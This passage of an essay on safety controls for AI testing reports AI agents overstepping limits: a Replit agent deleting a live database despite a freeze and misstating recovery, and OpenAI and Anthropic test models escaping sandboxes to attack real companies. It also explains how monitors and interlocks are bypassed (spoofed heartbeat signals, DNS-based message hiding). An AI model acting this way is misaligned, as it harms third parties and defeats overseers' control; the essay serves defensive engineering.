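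HEART has moderate empirical support. Kirwan and colleagues asked 30 assessors to estimate error rates that the researchers already knew, using HEART, the THERP handbook method or a third technique (*The Validation of Three Human Reliability Quantification Techniques*, 1997). Across the three methods, about 72 per cent of the estimates fell within a factor of 10 of the true value, and 38 per cent within a factor of 3. For an estimate of 0.1, a factor of 10 covers the range from 0.01 to 1. The study used industrial tasks, mainly from the nuclear sector, and did not test supervisors approving risky tests. HEART is therefore better suited to comparing a rushed review with an unhurried one than to predicting how many errors a particular supervisor will miss.

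### Amazon's extra approvals

Amazon's retail business turned to more human review after several outages in early March 2026. Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders in one outage on 5 March (Canadian Occupational Safety, *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*). Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, cites a Financial Times report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, planned to require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

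In a public statement, Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but the reference was removed before the meeting.

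Amazon does seem to have tightened approvals more generally. Internal documents quoted in NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems* describe temporary "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 critical systems. Canadian Occupational Safety reports that engineers working on these systems must get additional approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks. These rules are compatible with Amazon's denial if they apply to every change, whether or not AI was used.

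A few weeks earlier, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, one of several safeguards it added after an outage in December 2025. The outage affected one cost-tracking service in one region. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem without intervention, and that the resulting outage was "entirely foreseeable". Amazon blames misconfigured access controls. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer. A colleague who shares the engineer's deadline would be a weaker check than one from another team.

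None of these accounts gives the number of faults the extra approvals caught. The reviewers may also have less time for each change. NDTV reports that AI tools let Amazon's engineers ship more code, which caused problems in the traditional review process. Amazon also cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January. According to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*, several engineers said the cuts had left them with more urgent incidents to handle, but Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the increase in disruptions.

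A senior engineer with four hours a day for reviews can spend 30 minutes on each of eight changes. If AI tools double the number of changes, she has 15 minutes for each. If that raised the share of effect in HEART from 0.1 to 0.4, her error rate on routine checks would rise from 0.04 to 0.10. An extra approval could then add less protection than it appears to, especially if the same few people give all the approvals.

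*Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes an interview in which Eric Brandwine, an Amazon security engineer, doubts that repeated approvals work. He blames the normalization of deviance, although his example, hospital staff who stop responding to false alarms, is closer to habituation. He prefers narrow permissions, automated guardrails and a named person accountable for each agent. Hembree notes that Amazon has a commercial interest in this view, because human checks slow down the AI agents it sells.

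### Stop-work authority

Many industrial companies give every worker *stop-work authority*, the right to halt a job that looks unsafe. In the laboratory, it would let the evening engineer end the test without asking the supervisor who approved it. However, people who have this authority may still not use it.

Workers at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, had this authority in August 2012, when a pipe began to leak. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that some of those present suggested shutting the unit down. The unit kept running while they looked for the source of the leak, until the pipe ruptured and a cloud of flammable vapour engulfed 19 workers. This is another case chosen because it ended badly, so it shows only that the authority can fail.

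Training people to object may not solve the problem either. In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 anaesthetists to attend a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. Those who had already attended did not challenge their colleagues detectably more often. The trial was small and tested a single workshop, but it gives a laboratory little reason to rely on a training course. If a stop command took effect immediately and restarting required a fresh approval, the engineer would at least not have to win an argument while the test was running.

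### An approver outside the delivery team

Nobody invited NASA's safety staff to the conference call on the night before the Challenger launch. An approver from outside the team that wants the test has less to lose from a delay. The best evidence that an approver's stake in the outcome matters comes from pollution audits.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected some plants, assigned each an auditor, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under this system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their emissions.

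The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't separate the effect of independence from the effect of the repeated measurements. Auditors who misreport a reading to please a client differ from a supervisor who gives in to a deadline, but both depend on people who want a favourable answer. A laboratory could copy the whole arrangement by choosing approvers by rota, having them report to a manager with no stake in the test date, and rechecking a sample of the plans they approve.

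Independence has a price, since an outsider may understand the test less well and miss an error that a teammate would recognise.

### Refusals that need no justification

An approver who must justify a refusal has the same burden of proof as the Thiokol engineers had. The laboratory could let her refuse without giving a reason, at least until the next morning. She could then act on the kind of unease that OpenAI's testers felt before anyone had a measurement to support it.

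There is little direct evidence for this remedy. The closest parallel is the no-fault policy at many airlines, which promise not to punish pilots for going around. Pilots still continue most unstable approaches, so removing the penalty is evidently not enough. The figures do not show whether pilots would go around even less often without the promise.

Making refusals easier will also stop some sound tests. With 250 plans a year and the figures from the start of this section, about 2.5 plans would leave the machine online, causing an average of 0.5 break-ins. If the supervisor refused 5 per cent of the sound plans, the laboratory would lose about 12 evenings a year. If she also refused half of the faulty plans, she would prevent 0.25 break-ins, saving 50 evenings. But if she were no more uneasy about faulty plans than sound ones, she would refuse only 5 per cent of the faulty plans and save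 5 evenings. She would have to stop about 13 per cent of the faulty plans to break even.

The laboratory can tell which of these cases it is in by later checking the refused plans, and a sample of the approved ones, for faults.

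## How interlocks work and how they fail

Deadlines can still weaken an interlock by putting pressure on the people who choose its condition, connect its parts and keep them working, and on those who might defeat it when it gets in their way.

### Sensor, logic and actuator

An interlock has the same three parts as a process plant's automatic shutdown: a *sensor*, the *logic* that evaluates its reading, and an *actuator* that acts on the result. On a milling machine, a switch senses whether the guard door is closed, a controller reads the switch, and a relay cuts power to the motor if the door opens. All three parts have to work. If each fails 0.5 per cent of the times it is needed, the interlock fails about 1.5 per cent of the time, and perfect logic would only reduce that to about 1 per cent.

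Some AI safeguards lack an actuator. A program that emails the team when the model contacts an outside address has a sensor and logic, but nothing stops until someone reads the email and acts.

A dependable interlock *fails to a safe state*. Designers wire the guard switch so that current flows only while the door is shut, so a broken wire stops the machine just as an open door would. In the 17:30 test, the monitoring program could send a signal every five seconds, and the launch software could end the run if the signals stopped. If the monitor sent a signal only when it found trouble, nobody could tell a crashed monitor from a well-behaved model. A design has a *default to stop* if silence, doubt or a lapsed approval halts the operation.

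*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) includes a hazard analysis of Amazon's warehouse robots in which radio interference blocks an emergency stop command. The robot keeps driving because the system doesn't require it to confirm that it received the command. Negri proposes that the robot confirm within 10 milliseconds, and that the sender repeat the command up to three times if no confirmation arrives.

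Stopping is not always safe, however. Negri also lists a robot that cannot move as a hazard. Halting an AI agent while it is transferring a database could leave both copies incomplete, so designers have to decide on the safe state for each task.

An interlock should also be independent of what it guards. If a model can edit the list of addresses it may contact, the list does not restrain it. The laboratory can keep the list on a separate machine that the model cannot reach.

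Finally, somebody has to test the interlock, because a device that rarely has to act can break without anyone noticing. For hidden faults that arise at a constant rate λ and a test every *T* years, engineers approximate the average probability of failure on demand as

λ*T*/2,

since a fault lasts half the test interval on average before a test reveals it. Suppose a change to the laboratory's network breaks the interlock about once a year. With monthly tests, the interlock would fail on about 4 per cent of demands, and with daily tests on about 0.14 per cent. The formula assumes that every test finds the fault. A good test therefore tries to open an outside connection and confirms that the attempt fails, because a settings page may look correct while the connection is open.

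### Three interlocks for an AI test

The table lists three interlocks for the laboratory, based on these principles. The *workload* is whatever the laboratory is running, here the model and its tools. A *credential* is a password or digital key that gives a program access to something.

| Interlock | Sensor | Logic | Actuator | If it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No run without live monitoring | Receiver for the monitor's regular signal | Did a signal arrive in the last 15 seconds? | Launch software blocks or ends the run | The run stops |
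| Network access denied by default | Filter that reads each connection's destination | Is the address on the approved list? | Filter drops the connection | Nothing gets out, if the filter is the only route |
| Credentials that the workload cannot change | Database that reads the credential | Does it allow this operation? | Database rejects the operation | No new credentials, so new work stops |

Denying access by default makes mistakes easier to find. If an engineer forgets to approve an address that the test needs, the test fails and somebody complains. With a list of forbidden addresses, forgetting one causes no failure, so nobody notices the gap until the model uses it.

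The third interlock works only if the credential is narrow and the model can't get broader access another way. A read-only database credential prevents deletion, however the model interprets its instructions. It no longer does so if it also lets the model create new credentials, or if an administrator's password is in a file the model can open.

These interlocks also reduce the need to predict what an AI system will do. Negri points out that traditional machine-safety standards assume designers can specify a machine's behaviour in advance and list its possible faults. He argues that neither assumption holds for AI robots at scale. A network filter doesn't need such predictions because it checks where a connection is going, regardless of what led the model to attempt it.

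Negri's own, more ambitious proposal is a separate supervisor program that would watch for unfamiliar inputs and failing sensors and slow or stop the robot in stages. In March 2026 he listed the 30-day pilot with ten robots as not yet scheduled, so the design had not been proven in operation.

### Barcode scanning of medicines

Some of the best evidence that automatic checks reduce errors comes from barcode scanning in hospitals, which also use a second nurse to check medicines. The nurse giving the medicine scans it and the patient's wristband, and the computer compares both with the prescription. If they don't match, the computer alerts the nurse, who can correct the mistake or record a reason and carry on. The system is therefore an interlock with an easy override.

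Poon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, observed 14,041 doses in an American teaching hospital that was introducing bar-code scanning together with an electronic medication record. Not counting early or late doses, nurses made errors in 11.5 per cent of doses on units without the system and 6.8 per cent on units with it, a reduction of 41 per cent. Errors that could have harmed the patient fell from 3.1 to 1.6 per cent of doses.

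In the Sydney children's hospital, by contrast, mandatory double-checks had no detectable benefit. One plausible reason for the difference is that a nurse who expects the right medicine can influence a colleague but not a scanner. The two studies aren't directly comparable, though, because they counted errors differently and took place in different hospitals. Poon and colleagues also compared units before and after the change without assigning them at random. Some of the improvement may have come from the electronic record, which eliminated errors in copying out prescriptions.

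Scanning may also take less staff time. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing*, hospital pharmacists reported that scanning could replace a colleague's manual double-check.

### How nurses get round the scanner

In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied barcode scanning at five American hospitals. They watched and interviewed staff, attended meetings and analysed computer logs, and identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 probable causes.

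Some workarounds gave the scanner false information. Nurses scanned spare copies of patients' wristbands that staff had stuck to doorframes and carts or hung from belt rings. They also scanned one package several times instead of scanning each package in a dose. Other workarounds made the alert useless. Nurses muted the alarm, or left the computer cart in the corridor, where they could not see a warning that they had the wrong patient. When the software required a second nurse to confirm a high-risk medicine, that nurse sometimes did so without looking.

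In one month's logs from four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the medicine scan for 10.3 per cent of 307,698 doses. In about three-quarters of these overrides, the nurse recorded only that the barcode would not scan, so defiance does not seem to have been the main cause. Elsewhere in the study, the causes included smudged labels, chewed wristbands, flat batteries and carts too large for the patient's room.

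Logs understate the problem because a scan of a spare wristband looks the same as a scan of the one the patient is wearing. Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, had observers accompany nurses in four Dutch hospitals. The observers saw at least one workaround in 62.7 per cent of 5,793 doses. The American and Dutch figures are not directly comparable, because the Dutch study counted any departure from hospital procedure. An AI laboratory's logs could miss a workaround in the same way. If an engineer wrote a script that kept sending the "monitoring is live" signal after the monitor had crashed, the log would show an unbroken series of signals.

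The pressures that weaken human checks also encourage people to evade automatic ones. In the Dutch hospitals, the odds of a workaround were 3.6 times as high between 18:00 and 22:00 as in the early morning, and 5.6 times as high when there were at least six patients per nurse. These are associations, and busy wards may differ in other ways, but they suggest that a laboratory should check its interlocks most closely on evenings when it is short-staffed.

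### Guards that stop people working

Factory workers defeat guards for similar reasons. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports a German survey in which safety experts completed 940 questionnaires, mainly about metalworking companies. The experts estimated that workers had permanently defeated 14 per cent of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23 per cent. The project's full report, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), also drew on a detailed study of about 200 machines.

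Inspectors and machine operators described how and why workers had defeated machine guards. Some machines had special operating modes that could be used only with a guard defeated. Operators rated the resulting danger much lower than inspectors did, and many benefited from faster work and faced no consequences for the bypass.

KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) attributes much of the problem to machines that cannot be safely set up, adjusted or checked for faults. A guard that stops all movement when the door opens protects an operator during production, but a mechanic looking for a fault may need to see the machine move. *Report why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*, an article on British research into computer-controlled machine tools, also names poor machine design as a major influence on operators.

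AI tests without a classifier resemble these set-up modes, because the normal safeguard prevents the work. If the laboratory's software can only turn all protections on or off together, engineers who need one off will turn them all off. A dedicated test mode could turn off only the classifier and keep the network sealed and the monitoring running.

A follow-up survey between 2020 and 2022 suggests that the problem has persisted. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from DGUV, the umbrella body for Germany's statutory accident insurers, reports that 839 respondents estimated that safeguards had been defeated on an average of 27.2 per cent of machines. For companies in wood and metal processing, the estimate was 39.6 per cent. The lower overall figure does not establish an improvement since 2006, because the earlier survey covered protective devices in metalworking and the later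 one covered machines in all industries. Both surveys rely on estimates by people who knew the companies, not on a count of machines.

Workers also defeat some kinds of safeguard more often than others. In the later survey, 45 per cent of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, which include interlocked doors. Only 15 per cent said the same of devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less and stop a machine when someone reaches into a beam.

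### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine whose designers had removed interlocks that protected patients in earlier models. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

Earlier Therac machines used software mainly for convenience. Computing Cases' *System Safety* explains that the Therac-25 relied on software for control and safety checks, and its designers left out many of the hardware interlocks. This was dangerous because the machine could produce a very strong electron beam. For X-ray treatment, a metal target was supposed to convert that beam into X-rays, but in some of the accidents, software faults let the beam reach the patient without the target in place.

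An earlier model, the Therac-20, had a similar software fault, but it also had independent protective circuits, so the fault blew fuses instead of injuring patients. Because much the same fault killed patients on the Therac-25, comparing the two machines is close to a natural experiment on the value of an interlock.

The Therac-25's operator was supposed to be part of its protection. Mikey Dickerson, a former head of the U.S. Digital Service, writes in an opinion piece for Military Times that the machine often halted with poorly explained error messages, and that operators pressed "P" to proceed dozens or hundreds of times a day. In one case, an operator restarted it several times and unknowingly delivered repeated overdoses.

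Dickerson concludes that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is a design failure rather than a safeguard. The case supports a narrower conclusion, because these operators had learned that the messages rarely meant anything and had no reliable way to see the dose the patient had received. It doesn't show how operators would respond to rare, clear warnings.

The manufacturer later added a hardware circuit that detected an unsafe level of radiation and shut off the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe the circuit as an independent protection against a wide range of hardware and software faults. It did not require anyone to find every software fault first. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that the history of the machine is incomplete because there was never an official investigation.

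### When an interlock stops too much

Therac-25 operators learned to press "P" after halts that resemble what engineers call *nuisance trips*, in which an interlock stops a safe operation. Nuisance trips do harm even if the interlock catches nearly every real danger.

Suppose the laboratory runs 1,000 tests, and 10 of them start with an open route to the outside network. A sensitive interlock detects 99 per cent of the open routes but also stops 5 per cent of the sound tests. It then trips about 60 times, and about 50 of these are nuisance trips. If the engineers get used to nuisance trips and override half of all trips, including about half of the real ones, only about 5 of the 10 faulty tests stay stopped.

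A less sensitive interlock might detect only 90 per cent of the open routes and stop 0.5 per cent of the sound tests. It would trip about 14 times, and 9 of those trips would be real. If the engineers took these trips seriously and overrode only one in ten, about 8 of the 10 faulty tests would stay stopped. The override rates are invented, but they show why the detection rate alone is a poor measure of an interlock's protection.

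Designers can also reduce nuisance trips without missing more dangers. In a common arrangement, three sensors measure the same thing and the interlock trips when any two report danger. If each sensor gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, the interlock trips falsely only about 0.7 per cent of the time. If each sensor misses 1 per cent of real dangers, the interlock misses about 0.03 per cent. These figures hold only if the sensors fail independently.

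### Checking the wrong thing

An interlock can work as designed and still fail because the designer chose the wrong condition. Leveson and Turner believe that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as a situation that nobody considered. They consider the Therac-25 unusual because coding errors contributed to its accidents.

Koppel and colleagues found a small example in the barcode systems. A doctor had ordered 40 milligrams of a drug, and the pharmacy sent two 20-milligram tablets. The dose was correct, but the scanner would accept only the barcode of a single 40-milligram tablet. The designers had made it check the package against the order, when it should have checked the total dose. This mistake in the specification produced a nuisance trip, and the nurse had to override the alert to give the right treatment.

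In other cases, an interlock fails to stop a danger because its condition is wrong. Negri's analysis includes two hypothetical causes of an accident in which no component breaks. In one, a robot fails to recognise workers because they are wearing yellow vests, which its training did not cover. In the other, a system designed for 20 robots has to handle 50, and its response time rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds.

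"Block web traffic" would be the wrong specification if the laboratory wanted to keep the model from communicating with the outside. Computers also use a separate look-up service to translate web names into numerical addresses, and a program can hide messages in those look-ups. "Block every connection that is not on the list" would cover this route, unless someone had made an exception for the look-up service.

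### Faults in the set-up

In a *misconfiguration*, the specification is right but somebody has applied it wrongly. The rule may cover the wrong machine, or an engineer may have opened a port for yesterday's work and not closed it. An example from AI is the machines that were online during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

The laboratory can catch many of these mistakes by having the interlock try to open an outside connection before each run and allow the run only if the attempt fails. Nobody then has to remember to check.

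### Several interlocks with one weakness

A laboratory might install two interlocks so that one still works if the other breaks. This helps less if they share a weakness, because one event could then disable both. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*.

In one group of hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied, some batteries in the scanning equipment failed. Staff began charging the batteries continually, which wore them out faster, and the hospitals eventually replaced the batteries in every machine. Spare equipment would have helped little, because staff treated all of it the same way.

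A simple model shows the effect on reliability. Suppose two interlocks each fail on 1 demand in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000. Now suppose that a share β of each interlock's failures comes from causes that disable both. If *p* is the failure probability of one interlock, the chance that both fail is approximately

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

With β at 10 per cent, this is 0.001 + 0.00008, or about 1 in 930. The pair is about eleven times as likely to fail as it would be if the interlocks failed independently. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared causes, so reducing each interlock's own separate faults would hardly change the result.

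Software makes it common for interlocks to share a cause of failure. Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. An AI laboratory might likewise manage its network filter, credentials and monitoring through one administration tool, so that a single bad update weakens all three. Unplugging the network cable is a crude second interlock, but a software update cannot undo it.

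### The Replit deletion

An incident in July 2025 shows the difference between telling an AI agent not to do something and making it impossible. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing what they want. By his public account, he had declared a freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without permission. The agent still ran a command that erased the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to.

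The freeze was only an administrative control, and the agent still had a credential that worked on the live database. Lemkin published the agent's explanations of what it had done, but a language model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. There is stronger evidence that one command from the agent could destroy live data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, an agent that ignores an instruction destroys a test copy rather than the live database. The protection works even if nobody knows why the agent ignored the instruction.

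Separation only works if the agent has no way to reach the live system. If the password for the live database is in a file in the agent's working folder, the agent may find and use it. Changes still have to reach the live system eventually, so most of the danger comes at release. At that point, the developer needs a backup that the agent cannot delete and has to decide whether the change is safe.

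### Does an interlock only move the judgement elsewhere?

Interlocks arguably still depend on human judgement. The designer decides what counts as dangerous, and whoever holds the override key decides when to ignore the result. The tablet that the scanner rejected supports the first point, and the German surveys support the second. In the later survey, half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard, and one in five had seen the manufacturer's own staff defeat one.

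The objection is right that an interlock moves a judgement from the supervisor to the designer, but moving the judgement can improve it. A designer can take a week over a decision that the supervisor has to make at 17:30 with the evening team waiting, and colleagues can review it before anyone's schedule depends on the answer. But the designer does not know what is unusual about tonight's test. A designer's mistake also affects every run on every shift, whereas different supervisors are likely to make different mistakes.

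That consistency makes a designer's mistake easier to find. If an interlock monitors the wrong network card, a single planted fault will reveal the mistake. A supervisor who misses 20 per cent of errors would catch ten planted errors in a row about 11 per cent of the time, so ten tests might not reveal that she misses any. The advantage is smaller for an interlock that fails only in unusual conditions, such as a sensor that fails to detect yellow vests, because the tester has to think of those conditions.

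The judgement of the person with the key is harder to improve, because that person faces the same deadlines as any other approver. The key-holder does decide less often, only when the interlock trips or somebody asks for a bypass. How strictly managers treat those requests seems to matter. DGUV's respondents estimated that 33 per cent of machines had a defeated safeguard in companies where superiors tolerated the practice, compared with 22.9 per cent where they did not. Accidents caused by a defeated safeguard were about twice as common in the tolerant companies, at 36.8 against 17.9 per cent. Tolerance may not be the cause, because those companies may also have had older or less practical machines.

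EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports that Stefan Otto, the machine-safety specialist who wrote up the survey, considers superiors the best protection against tampering until every workplace has protective devices that are easy to use and hard to tamper with. An interlock that people can bypass therefore still depends on managers refusing to allow it.

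## What the controls did when AI systems ran with safeguards off

Developers have often run AI systems with a safeguard off and a substitute in its place, and a few of these arrangements have failed publicly. The published accounts, the oldest of which involves a car, describe single incidents rather than experiments, but they show what people and mechanisms did in place of a safeguard on a real system.

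### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the seconds before the crash in detail.

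The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber's system could also brake, but when it detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it first waited one second because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent stops. If the system could no longer avoid the crash by then, it only slowed the car gradually and sounded an alert.

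Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to make up for the missing braking. It told operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, and to take over in an emergency, but the system did not warn them when the one-second wait began.

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, waited, and sounded the alert with 0.2 seconds left. The operator had been looking down for five of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

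The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The operator was not watching. She spent 34 per cent of the drive looking down, excluding stops in traffic. If she could respond only to hazards that appeared while she was watching the road, she would have missed about a third of them. That miss rate is more than three times the planning figure of 0.1 for a trained person responding to an alarm.

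Emergency braking would not have depended on the operator's attention. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with the braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard car of the same model and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

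Uber had also weakened the human substitute. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it put more cars on the road. Supervisors could check operators through a camera inside the car but rarely did. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber therefore had evidence before the crash that the human substitute sometimes failed.

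Familiarity probably made this worse, since the operator had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at noticing an automated system's failures as they become rarer. The agency named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

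Under industry's tests for a substitute safeguard, the operator counted as a named owner, but she did not reduce the risk as much as Volvo's braking, which she replaced. The arrangement also had no time limit, since the braking was off whenever Uber's system drove. It was avoidable too, because after the crash Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo so that both systems could run together.

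### OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its products. The models also lacked the products' standing instructions and the second model that reviews risky actions.

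The main substitute was a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with no direct internet connection. Monitoring software and on-call staff backed up this engineered control. The agents got out through an internal service they were allowed to use for installing software.

The table shows what OpenAI's staff saw and did in 2026.

| Date | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July incident |
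| 27 June | An alert led responders to ExploitGym agents probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | The software service had failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the known flaws |
| 7 July | A rebuilt service was running | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
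| 11–13 July | OpenAI had not noticed the intrusion | Tests continued while agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to ExploitGym, and then to the link with Hugging Face | They stopped the test, blocked new runs and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI also says in its public account that the wider implications of the message board and the internet access were not yet understood in May. As on Piper Alpha, one group had information that another group needed. The team that saw the forbidden access needed a way to reach whoever could stop the tests. A better shift handover would not have been enough, because no shift change was involved.

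The on-call staff in June had more information. They knew that agents from a hacking test were leaving each other messages and using the software service to reach further into the network. OpenAI does not explain why the staff advised against stopping. They may have thought the alert had an innocent explanation, because the test was supposed to involve hacking. A supervisor who approves such tests faces the same difficulty, because some worrying behaviour looks like the behaviour she has approved.

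Stopping that run might not have prevented the July intrusion, because later runs escaped through a different flaw. But agents had taken administrator control of the service on 26 June, the day before the alert. If the responders had stopped the run and examined the service thoroughly, they might have discovered the takeover eight days sooner.

The decision to resume testing on 7 July is the closest parallel to the 17:30 approval, because it meant running the models without classifiers again on the assumption that the sandbox would contain them. OpenAI's timeline does not include who made the decision or what evidence they had. Agents reached the public internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, at most about a day after testing resumed.

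A simple connection test before the restart might have given false reassurance. OpenAI records that three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, but the agents later found another route. Such a test can still catch forgotten cables and settings.

During the intrusion, agents took credentials from Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, which did not yet know that its agents were responsible, contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

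The agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Those systems had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI might have taken longer to find out if the agents had left them alone. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37. Between the alert and then, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

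Stopping the test therefore came too late to protect Hugging Face. By the time OpenAI made contact on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials as part of its own response. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, but it then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

OpenAI had designed the sandbox with several restrictions, but these restrictions did not protect against a flaw in the software service. The people responsible for the sandbox had several chances to intervene but did not stop the tests for good until after the damage was done.

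The test itself caused some of the demand on the sandbox. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model, and its creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to appear there. Removing tasks known to be impossible would be a form of elimination, but only a partial remedy, because a merely difficult task can also lead a model to look for a way round it.

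OpenAI later tested the missing safeguards and found that its classifiers would have flagged the models' work as unsafe. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. When the models ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product, their tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. OpenAI calls the last two results preliminary, and it obtained them after it knew what to look for.

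If the results hold, OpenAI may have switched off more safeguards than the measurement required. The classifiers had to be off because they would have blocked the hacking the test was meant to measure. A reviewer that blocked only actions outside the test would probably have interfered less, and a dedicated test mode could have kept that reviewer running.

### Anthropic's tests with an open connection

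OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and stopped all such tests the same day. By 24 July it had found the three incidents in which its models broke into real companies' systems.

The classifiers and the usual misuse monitoring were off. A sealed network was supposed to contain the models instead, but it had an open internet connection. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments, knew about the connection, which Anthropic blames on a misunderstanding between the two companies. Nobody had noticed anything that called for a decision, whereas people at OpenAI saw warning signs and misjudged them. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

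In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic reports that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone who looked at the transcripts every eight hours would have seen each run at least once before it ended. Even occasional checks like these could have limited the damage, provided that the person recognised what the transcript showed. At Uber, the operator had only a few seconds, which is a strong argument for automatic braking.

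In the first of the three incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target in four runs, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model recognised in every run that the company was real, but that did not make it stop, and nobody stopped it.

In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry from which programmers install code. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. This engineered control worked without anyone at Anthropic or Irregular knowing about the danger, but only after some of the harm had occurred.

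In the third case, an internal research model broke into a company's application, concluded that its target was real and stopped on its own. Counting this as a safeguard would be risky, because the model kept attacking in most of the reruns that Anthropic started from points in the same transcript. Anthropic says the original outcome may have been lucky.

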